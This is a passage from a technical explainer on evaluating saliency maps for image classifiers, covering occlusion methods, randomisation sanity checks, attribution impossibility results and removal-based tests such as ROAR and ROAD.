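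Between rounds, Vasu and Long adjust the map with a second one, aiming to make it follow the outlines of objects. They take features from a network trained on ImageNet, compare every position in the photograph with every other, and shift importance towards positions that resemble each other. If the first pass marks part of a snowboard, the adjustment tends to spread the marking over the rest of it.

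They compared the three methods on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. Deletion and insertion are the two tests of pixel ranking that Petsiuk and colleagues used. The next two scores measure the overlap between the highlighted area and the outline, from 0 to 1, and the last measures how often the brightest pixel fell inside the outline.

| Measure | LIME | RISE | Vasu and Long |
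|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.901 | 0.185 | 0.188 |
| Insertion | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overlap (F1) | 0.154 | 0.138 | 0.237 |
| Overlap (intersection over union) | 0.097 | 0.137 | 0.152 |
| Brightest pixel inside outline | 16% | 25% | 42% |

Vasu and Long's method beats RISE only on the measures that involve human outlines. It ties on insertion and is very slightly worse on deletion. They therefore showed that their maps are more plausible, but not that they are more faithful. This is expected, because the adjustment compares features without considering which class the map is for. Vasu and Long also report scores divided by the number of highlighted pixels, and on these their method leads on all five measures, though only very slightly on deletion. All of these per-pixel scores except deletion improved over the rounds, which they take as a sign that the classifier's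 influence on the map was shrinking.

Some of RISE's figures may also be too low. The brightest pixel in its maps hit the object 25% of the time here but 51% to 56% of the time in Petsiuk and colleagues' tests on MS-COCO, although the set-ups may have differed. RISE's F1 is almost equal to its intersection over union, but F1 is normally well above intersection over union, as it is for the other two methods.

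### Fill colour, block size and number of masks

All these methods measure the effect of replacing part of the photograph, but the replacement itself can also affect the score. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may label "balloon". Blurring avoids hard edges, but a good classifier can often infer what was in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so the score barely changes. Another variant, which *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) traces to 2014, fills the block with random pixel values. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) tried both black and blurred fill on the same images. With blurred fill, leaving a region of a given size visible preserved the classifier's confidence in more of the images. They suspect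 that the edges of the black areas had lowered the scores.

No fill is neutral, just as no baseline is neutral for Integrated Gradients. A black square over a black dog hides its eyes and fur texture but leaves much of its colour, so the map may show the dog as less important than it would if the square were grey.

Block size has a similar effect. A block that covers one of the dog's ears leaves the other ear and the muzzle visible, so the score may not change. A block that covers the whole head also covers some of the window frame, so both get the same credit. Vasu and Long also found stripes across some of their maps, for instance on a handbag and an oven, when the window size and the step were poorly matched.

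RISE maps are noisier when they are computed from fewer masks. The formula divides by the expected number of masks that show a pixel, rather than the actual number. If masks show each cell half the time and every masked image scores the same, the map should be flat, but a pixel visible in 55 of 100 masks comes out 10% too bright. With such masks, the typical error from this source is $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 10% for 100 masks and about 1% for 8,000. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that even their maps were sometimes noisy, especially when the objects in a photograph differed in size.

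More accurate maps therefore need more model runs. A block 64 pixels wide that moves in steps of 8 pixels has 21 positions in each direction on a 224-pixel image, which makes 441 runs. Halving the step raises this to 1,681. RISE takes 4,000 to 8,000 runs, and Grad-CAM only one. On the same hardware, Chockler and colleagues measured about 10 seconds per image for RISE, about 4 for LIME and almost no time for Grad-CAM. Each run returns the scores of all classes, so the runs that produce a "dog" map with RISE or a sliding block can also produce the "car mirror" map. With Vasu and Long's method, only the first pass can be reused for other classes, because the method chooses later masks for one class.

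### The smallest region that keeps the label

Instead of scoring every pixel, one can ask how little of the photograph the classifier needs. DD-CAM asks this about feature maps, and Chockler and colleagues ask it about pixels. Let $x_E$ be the photograph with only the pixels in $E$ visible, and let $N(x)$ now stand for the top class of $x$. They define an explanation as a set $E$ for which

$$N(x_E) = N(x) \quad \text{and} \quad N(x_{E'}) \neq N(x) \ \text{ for every smaller set } E' \text{ inside } E$$

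The region $E$ must be enough to produce the label, and no smaller part of it may be enough on its own. A different region elsewhere in the photograph may still be enough with fewer pixels. This definition comes from the theory of actual causality, which the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed to say when one particular event caused another. Each pixel acts as a switch, and when every switch is off, turning on the pixels in $E$ causes the label to return. This assumes that the switches are independent, which Chockler and colleagues argue is true for images because covering one part of a picture doesn't change the other pixels.

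Each pixel also has a degree of responsibility, which is $1/k$ if the smallest explanation that contains it has $k$ pixels, and 0 if no explanation contains it. In the first two-cell example, suppose the class ranks first whenever its score is above 0.5. Cell A alone is enough for the label, so its responsibility is 1. Cell B adds 0.1 to the score but never changes the label, so its responsibility is 0. If both cells were needed for the label, each would have a responsibility of ½.

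No known method can find exact explanations efficiently, so Chockler and colleagues' tool, rex, approximates them:

1. It cuts the photograph at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier on every combination of them, 14 in all apart from the complete image.
2. A rectangle that keeps the label alone gets a responsibility of 1. If two rectangles are necessary together, each gets ½.
3. It cuts the responsible rectangles into four again and repeats the test. When two are necessary together, it leaves one intact while it divides the other.
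4. It stops when the pieces have fewer than 10 pixels or all four are equally responsible, then starts again from a new random cut. After 20 such rounds it averages the results into a map.
5. It reveals pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns.

The final region always preserves the label, though it may contain a few unnecessary pixels. Because rex checks only whether the top label stays the same, it also works on a classifier that reports no scores. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the rear tyre alone was enough for the classifier to return the label "bus".

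Across four sets of photographs, rex's regions covered on average 3% to 4% of the image for ResNet-50, compared with 5% to 11% for LIME and 8% to 13% for RISE. Chockler and colleagues had to apply rex's last step to the LIME and RISE maps to make this comparison, and rex's lead on size is unsurprising because it is designed to find small regions. For a vision transformer, rex's regions grew to between 14% and 22% of the image, and LIME did better than rex on the insertion test in all four sets. A region of 3% may also leave out part of what the classifier used. It can show that a tyre on a blank background is enough for the label, but the classifier may have used the windows as well in the complete photograph.

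### Several regions for one image

A photograph can contain more than one sufficient region. Shitole and colleagues searched for these regions systematically in 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with the stricter requirement that a region keep at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence in the class. They divided each photograph into 49 patches. The search started from the patches that an existing heat map marked as important, added one patch at a time, and kept the most promising combinations. For 80% of the photographs, 10 patches or fewer were enough, which is at most about a fifth of the picture.

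They report an average of about two such regions per image if the regions may not overlap, and about five if they may share one patch. Their own breakdown fits these averages badly. In the widest search, 79% of images have a single region when no overlap is allowed, which implies an average of only about 1.2, and 59% have a single region when one shared patch is allowed.

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023), a later check, suggests that the answer depends heavily on the network and on what counts as sufficient. Its tool, MULTEX, moves a circular spotlight over a rex map, widens it until the network gives the original label again, and then trims the region. The table gives the share of about 3,900 ImageNet photographs in which MULTEX found at least two separate regions, calculated from the paper's counts.

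| Network | Top label survives | Top label and 90% of confidence survive |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 48% |
| ConvNeXt | 98% | 13% |
| Vision transformer | 31% | 5% |

For ResNet-50, a single map quite often shows only one of several sufficient regions. For the vision transformer this is uncommon, at least under the stricter test. These counts include only what one search found, so the true shares could be higher.

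The looser test can still reveal regions that a single map would miss. ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and MULTEX found three regions that were each sufficient for that label. Two contained part of the racket. The third was a piece of the player's shorts, and it gave the label slightly higher confidence, 0.25 against about 0.23 for the others. None of these confidences is high, so the result is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of a defect.

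Shitole and colleagues display their regions in a Structured Attention Graph. Up to three sufficient regions are at the top, and below each are copies with one patch missing, labelled with the confidence that remains. Unlike a heat map, the graph can show how parts of an image act in combination. In one example, a network labelled a seashore "shopping cart". The graph showed that a fence on the shore gave 52% confidence by itself and more than 83% together with its reflection in the water, though the reflection alone was not enough.

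To test the display, Shitole and colleagues showed 60 students ten photographs, each with two partly covered versions, and asked which version would score higher. Students with a graph averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10, compared with 5.3 for those with a Grad-CAM map and 5.4 for those with a map from another method, I-GOS. Guessing would give 5. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports an average of 57% without any explanation, so the single maps didn't help. The task favoured the graphs, which directly show the effect of covering patches, and students took longer to read them. In a further test with 40 people, scores fell when the display lacked either the copies with missing patches or a feature that highlighted the relevant parts of the graph on a click.

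## Whether a map depends on what the model learned

A network with random weights has learned nothing. If a saliency method produces the same map for that network as for a trained one, the map contains no information about what the trained network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea and applied them to methods already in wide use.

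### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaces trained weights with random ones. The main version randomises the layers one after another, from the last to the first, and computes a new map after each step. A second version randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others. The other test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. Large networks can memorise random labels, and those in the study reached over 95% accuracy on the training images with shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new images. A map for such a network shouldn't look like a good explanation of the true label.

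Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps. They also ran both tests on smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). They compared the maps by eye and with four measures. Two were rank correlations, which measure how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance. One used the signed values and the other used absolute values. The third, SSIM (structural similarity), compares light and dark patterns patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. Gradient maps for 50 photographs scored close to zero on all four measures when compared with random noise, so a high score does indicate resemblance.

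| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| SmoothGrad | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit stays marked |

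Guided backpropagation, which did worst, computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back, which gives crisp, attractive outlines. The outlines hardly changed even when every weight was random, and neither did the maps of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues also tested a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, and its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from a random network's.

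For Integrated Gradients, the result depends on whether the attributions keep their signs. The outline of a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights, and the rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored. When signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began. The outline survives because black pixels get zero attribution when the baseline is black. The whole background of an MNIST image is black, so the digit appears even if the gradients are random.

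Two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients replied that the method passes if the test uses signed values, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. That is a fair defence of the method's numerical values, but it doesn't help someone looking at a map drawn without signs.

Grad-CAM's pass is also not clear-cut. Its maps changed visibly, but on SSIM they stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps of the two guided methods did, possibly because any two smooth, coarse maps score as somewhat similar on such a measure. SmoothGrad also passes, although the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that its maps turn into a noisy edge drawing rather than plain noise.

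### Why some maps look like edge drawings

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. It uses no classifier, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like some saliency maps. They studied a network with a single filter and traced part of the resemblance to how convolutional networks work.

Most convolutional networks set negative filter responses to zero, an operation called ReLU. Suppose a network's score is the sum of the remaining responses. Each pixel contributes to several neighbouring responses, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the positive ones. In the row of pixels below, a dark area meets a bright one, and both areas continue beyond the ends of the row. The filter, chosen arbitrarily, adds the pixel itself to three times its left neighbour, then subtracts twice its right neighbour.

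| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Response after ReLU | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The gradient is 2 in both flat areas and differs only around the boundary, because the ReLU sets some responses to zero there. The map would therefore show an outline even though the network has learned nothing.

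In deep networks, plain gradient maps depend heavily on the weights, while guided backpropagation maps keep the image's outlines even when the weights change. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that guided backpropagation and a related method, DeconvNet, essentially recover part of the input image, and that the recovered picture is unrelated to the network's decision. This would explain why the maps are sharp and look similar from class to class.

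Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied a wider family of methods that alter the backward pass, and found a problem they call convergence. It is easiest to see with a rule that multiplies the backward signal only by positive numbers. Suppose that the signal consists of two numbers, and that at each layer the rule replaces $(a, b)$ with $(2a + b,\ a + 2b)$. The signal for "dog" starts as $(1, 0)$ and the signal for "car mirror" as $(0, 1)$:

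$$(1,0) \to (2,1) \to (5,4) \to (14,13), \qquad (0,1) \to (1,2) \to (4,5) \to (13,14)$$

After three layers the two signals are almost the same, and a few more layers would make them indistinguishable on a colour scale. The class at the top and the weights near it have lost their influence on the map. Ordinary gradients avoid this because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Sixt and colleagues report that this convergence can occur only in methods that modify the backward pass, so gradient methods and black-box methods avoid it, though they may have other faults.

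*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) objects that such theories describe behaviour that was already known and predict nothing new. It also notes that methods with a modified backward pass have helped to find spurious correlations, which suggests that their maps have some connection to the model. It proposes that the maps show the input information used in a decision, not how important each input was. Even if this is right, a viewer who takes a bright pixel to be an important one still misreads the map.

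### Tests on other images

In an MNIST image, the digit is the only thing there. A random network may respond mostly to the digit too, so its map and the trained network's map could look alike and both be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, suspect that something similar happens with ImageNet photographs, which usually show one centred object. They therefore made up tasks in which a trained network has to use something that a random one wouldn't single out:

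- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete. On complete digits, its guided backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.
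- They put two ImageNet photographs side by side, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a fixed group of five classes. Its accuracy was about 77%. The map for the trained network marked only the espresso, while the map for a random network marked both.

Plain gradients and guided backpropagation did equally well on all of this. Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on what a model has learned, which is more than the original tests suggested. But Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye, on tasks they had designed to make the difference large. Their results don't overturn the original finding for ordinary photographs of a single object, which are often what people use heat maps on. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist, still gives guided backpropagation as its example of a sanity-check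 failure.

Yona and Greenfeld seem right to conclude, more generally, that a saliency method should depend on the model but that this requirement can't help much in choosing between methods, because so many meet it on a suitable task.

### Noise passes the test

Binder and colleagues accept that random weights should change a map, but they object to ranking methods by how much it changes. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the regions that each map marked as most important and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did better on this test than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation does worse on the test with random weights. LRP divides the class score among the inputs of each neuron, layer by layer, down to the pixels. Several of the researchers helped introduce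 LRP, so they have a stake in the question, but their two main arguments can be checked independently.

The first argument is that a noisy map gets an excellent score. SSIM is a product of two factors, and the second compares patches $A$ and $B$ from the two maps by their variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ and their covariance $\sigma_{AB}$:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

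With variances of 0.04 and a small constant $C_2$ of 0.0009, this factor is 1 for identical patches and about 0.5 if the covariance is 0.02. If one patch is pure noise, the covariance is close to zero and the factor is about 0.01. A low score counts as evidence that the map depends on the weights, so a program that used the weights only to seed a pattern of random dots would get a nearly perfect result. Plain gradients in deep networks behave rather like noise, which may explain part of their success on the test.

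The second argument is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of VGG-16 and randomised the rest. Areas such as a lake surface and some grass stayed dark on the maps because the lower layers barely responded to them, which left little signal for any later layer, trained or random, to use.

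Strong activations also tend to stay influential when weights are randomised. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are at least five times as large. If the random weights give the stronger group a positive total contribution, the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of matching it. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of ResNet-34, which has these connections, the raw class scores still correlated strongly with the originals.

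This second argument is weaker once every layer is random, because no trained lower layers are left. Even then, guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. The finding that it fails on ordinary photographs therefore holds, but comparing two methods halfway through the randomisation means little.

Binder and colleagues recommend the test only as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the map. They suggest ignoring regions to which the lower layers don't respond and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections, but admit that each kind of network would need its own version of these fixes. They also concede that the results of their blurring test depend on how one alters the image.

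Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to the last three layers of VGG16 and, citing these criticisms, treats it as one diagnostic among others. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) gives random weights to ten randomly chosen layers and scores each method as one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. Choosing layers at random avoids always starting at the top, but a method that produced pure noise would still score close to 1. Ten layers are also a larger share of a small network than of a large one, which matters when a study compares networks of different sizes.

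Passing a randomisation test shows that the weights make some difference to the map, but it is no evidence that the marked regions drove the prediction. Poolpol and colleagues similarly warn that a heat map of a medical image may overlap with a lesion merely because of the image's structure.

### What a complete map cannot tell you

Some methods depend on the model's weights but still can't show whether the score would rise or fall if a given part of the image changed a little, though people often use them to find this out. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the change in output from the baseline to the image. It is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the value its own function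 would get alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method based on the rule from economics that averages over every order of the inputs.

The fur example shows the difficulty. As before, the baseline is 0 and the picture has a fur value of 2. Here are three possible models, each made of straight segments between the values shown:

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Score at 2 | Effect of slightly more fur | Credit for fur |
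|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | 0 | 1 | 1 | None | 1 |
| Rises steadily | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Score rises | 1 |
| Peaks and falls | 0 | 2 | 1 | Score falls | 1 |

With one input, completeness alone fixes the credit at $1 - 0 = 1$, whatever the model does between the baseline and the picture. Someone who sees only the 1 can't tell which of the three models produced it. With more inputs, completeness fixes only the total, and linearity extends the argument to each input separately. Conversely, two models can behave identically near the picture but give the fur different credit because they differ near the baseline.

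The theorem needs two conditions. The baseline must include values outside the small range of changes that the user cares about, which a black image normally does. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bends outside it. Networks of moderate size that use ReLU meet this condition easily. Now suppose that a user has any rule at all for deciding, from an input's credit, which of two behaviours the model has. Let the specificity be the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the model has the first behaviour, and the sensitivity its worst-case chance when the model has the second. Then

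$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin flip gets ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule is guaranteed to beat it.

This is a worst case over all models in the family, and real training might produce only well-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For a very simple family of curves, the credit had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them image collections, and changed single inputs by up to 10% of their range. They tested whether a user could tell from the credit whether raising the input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images they too were close to guessing.

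The image result is weaker evidence against heat maps than it seems, because the experiments treated each pixel as a separate input, while people reading a heat map mostly care about regions. But the theorem also applies to groups of inputs, so grouping pixels into regions doesn't avoid the problem in principle.

The theorem doesn't rule out answering a narrower question or explaining a simpler model. A plain gradient gives the right answer for sufficiently small changes, and all the usual methods work on a linear model. Grad-CAM and RISE aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but that doesn't guarantee they do better. A user can also skip the map and run the model repeatedly on altered images. If changing an input by a given amount can never change the output by more than that amount, about 20,000 runs can detect with over 90% sensitivity whether a 5% change to ten watermark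 pixels can move the output by more than 1%. By the same formula, a single pixel takes about five runs. Many of the 20,000 runs are needed to test combinations of pixels.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that such failures occur when people use a method to answer a question it was not designed for. This fits the theorem well. Integrated Gradients divides up the difference between a photograph and a baseline, and in the fur example it does so exactly. People go wrong when they use the result to predict what a small change would do.

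### Changing the gradients without changing the predictions

Plain gradients escape the theorem for tiny changes, but they have a weakness that comes from the last step of the classifier. Srinivas and Fleuret set it out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020). Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. Add the same function $g(I)$ of the image to every raw score, and it cancels:

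$$\frac{\exp(S_c + g)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k + g)} = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}, \qquad \text{but} \qquad \frac{\partial (S_c + g)}{\partial I} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial I}$$

The new classifier gives every image the same probabilities as the old one, but its gradient maps can look completely different. In the photograph of the dog and the car mirror, suppose $g$ is ten times the brightness of a patch of sky, and that brightness is 0.5. Then $g$ adds 5 to each raw score, so the four scores go from 4, 3, 1 and 0 to 9, 8, 6 and 5. "Dog" still has a probability of 70% and "car mirror" 26%. But the gradient for the sky has gone up by 10 for all four classes, so the sky may now be the brightest part of every map, including the one for "bicycle".

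These maps correctly show that the raw scores now depend on the sky. They mislead only someone who wants to know why the classifier prefers one class to another. Adding $g$ has the same effect on Integrated Gradients, and on methods that cover parts of the image, if they use raw scores. Standard training adjusts the weights through the probabilities, so it does little to keep $g$ small, but this doesn't show how large such a shared term is in ordinary networks.

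One remedy is to compute the map for the probability, but the probability's gradient becomes tiny when the classifier is almost certain. Another is to compute the map for the difference between two raw scores, such as "dog" minus "car mirror". This difference also cancels the shared term, and it determines which of the two classes ranks higher.

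## Whether the highlighted regions drive the prediction

The direct way to test whether the regions marked on a heat map drive the prediction is to remove them and see whether the prediction changes. A randomisation test can't show this. The result of the removal test depends on what replaces the removed regions. In a 2026 study of breast scans, the choice of replacement determined whether the best maps clearly beat a random ordering.

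### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues turned removal into two scores that researchers still use. For the deletion score, a program sorts the pixels by their value on the map, blackens the highest-ranked batch, runs the classifier, and repeats until the whole image is black. It then plots the class probability against the share of pixels removed and takes the area under the curve. A good map makes the probability fall early, so the area is small. For the insertion score, the program starts with a blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. With $n$ equal steps and probabilities $f_0, \dots, f_n$, the area is

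$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f_{i-1} + f_i}{2}$$

Suppose a photograph of a dog on a lawn has four equal regions and a "dog" probability of 0.70. Covering the head always lowers the probability by 0.40, covering the body by 0.20 and covering the lawn by 0.05. Covering the sky has no effect. A good map and a random order then give these deletion curves:

| Regions covered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
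|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good map: head, body, lawn, sky | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Random: lawn, head, sky, body | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

The average over all 24 possible orders is also about 0.38. If the program instead starts from a blank picture and restores the regions in the same two orders, the insertion areas are 0.54 and 0.37.

Petsiuk and colleagues didn't use human outlines of objects in either score. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road under it, a test based on the car's outline would penalise a map for correctly marking the road. On ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 network, their own method, RISE, had a deletion area of 0.108, compared with 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for a sliding block. The comparison didn't include removing pixels in a random order, so it doesn't show how much the probability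 would have fallen regardless of which pixels were removed first.

Deletion, like a sliding block, handles duplicated evidence badly. If either of two cells is enough for a high score, the score drops only when the second is removed. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that the test then wrongly counts the cell removed first as useless.

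### Retraining after removal

A half-blackened photograph is unlike the images in an ordinary training set, so the probability may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the evidence is gone. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs classified 0.5% of these images correctly, compared with 76.68% of intact ones. New networks trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had survived, but the original network had not been trained on images with so many missing pixels.

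Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the map marked the right pixels, accuracy should fall even though the networks were trained on altered images. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image collections, making 540 altered datasets and training five networks on each. The table gives some of the accuracies for Food-101, a collection of food photographs. Accuracy on the unaltered images was 84.5%, and a lower accuracy after pixels are replaced indicates a better ranking.

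| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.7% | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 81.2% | 78.9% | 69.6% |
| Plain gradient | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 84.0% | 83.8% | 80.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 80.1% | 77.3% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 84.0% | 84.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 79.3% | 64.8% | 8.3% |

Removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest hardly reduced accuracy, while removing random pixels reduced it far more. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient before averaging, did much better than everything else in the table.

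The poor results depend partly on the sign of the values. These rankings put pixels with large negative gradients last, whereas most programs that draw heat maps ignore the sign. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values from the three basic methods, which ranks pixels by magnitude alone, all three did slightly better than random, which is still poor. So the finding that they are worse than random doesn't apply to maps as people usually see them.

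Retraining also changes what the test measures. In a small demonstration, Hooker and colleagues made data with 16 features that all shared some random noise, but only four carried information about the label. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, as the worst possible ranking would. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it held until they began removing the informative features. Hooker and colleagues take this as evidence for retraining. But by their own formula, the original model would normally give the 12 features some weight, because they help it estimate the shared noise and subtract it. Removing them therefore disrupts that model, even though a retrained model can do without them.

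ROAR therefore tests whether a map marks information about the label, which may differ from the information the original model used. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two pixels, each black or white at random, where the label is the colour of the first pixel. The model relies on the first pixel half the time and on the second the other half, and a perfect map always marks the pixel the model used. Removing the marked pixel leaves the label readable in half the cases. A map that always marks the first pixel contains no information about the model, but it gets a better ROAR score because removing that pixel always removes the information about the label.

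Duplicated evidence remains a problem for ROAR. If a watermark and a lesion both predict the diagnosis, and the original network used only the watermark, a network retrained without the watermark can use the lesion and stay accurate. ROAR would then give a poor score to a map that had correctly marked the watermark. Hooker and colleagues expect accuracy to drop sharply once all the duplicates are gone, so they test several levels of removal.

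### Filling the gaps less visibly

The shape of the blanked area can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object and ROAR blanks it out, but a retrained network can still get the answer from the position of the blank area. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. To test whether this happens with ordinary maps, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using only the shapes of the removed areas and no pixel values. With some maps, it classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

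Their solution, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the filling hard to notice. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and adds a little noise. The four direct neighbours count twice as much as the four diagonal ones:

$$x = \tfrac{1}{6} \sum_{\text{direct}} x_j + \tfrac{1}{12} \sum_{\text{diagonal}} x_j$$

If the direct neighbours each have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets $0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves the equations for all of them together.

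Rong and colleagues then ranked eight map methods by removing either the most important pixels first or the least important first. With a good map, accuracy should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The table shows how well different versions of the test agreed, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Average colour | Neighbour filling |
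|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with the average colour, the two removal orders produced unrelated rankings. One version of SmoothGrad was the best of four related methods in one order and the worst in the other. With neighbour filling, it came first in both, and retraining made much less difference to the rankings, so ROAD leaves retraining out. Without it, testing one map method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes, and the test examines the original network, which the map is supposed to explain.

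A correlation of 0.58 still leaves considerable disagreement. Rong and colleagues suggest that the two orders may measure different skills, since a method could be good at finding irrelevant pixels and poor at finding decisive ones. Even tests that agree can be wrong, because they can share a bias.

Song and colleagues found one such bias, which favours maps whose marked pixels clump together. They removed half of each bird photograph at random, without using any information about the model, and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels but 28% when they removed a rectangle of the same area. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from the surrounding pixels, whereas a rectangle can hide the bird's whole head. Blurring a map should therefore improve its score, although blurring can't add information about the model. Slight blurring did improve the average ROAR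 score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81, though often only by a little.

SmoothGrad-Squared's large lead may therefore come partly from the shape of the areas it marks. Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels spread over the image. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how patchy each map is alongside its score. Comparing maps with random blocks of a similar shape would also help, because scattered random pixels are too easy to beat.

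*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a study of mammograms, still uses ROAD. It fills in the most salient pixels, at five levels between 1% and 20% of the breast, and measures the drop in the classifier's score. It then subtracts the drop from filling in the same number of least salient pixels and averages the differences. A map with no information should get 0 and a faithful one more than 0. This is easier to interpret than a deletion area, which has no fixed value for a useless map.

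### Seven map methods on breast MRI

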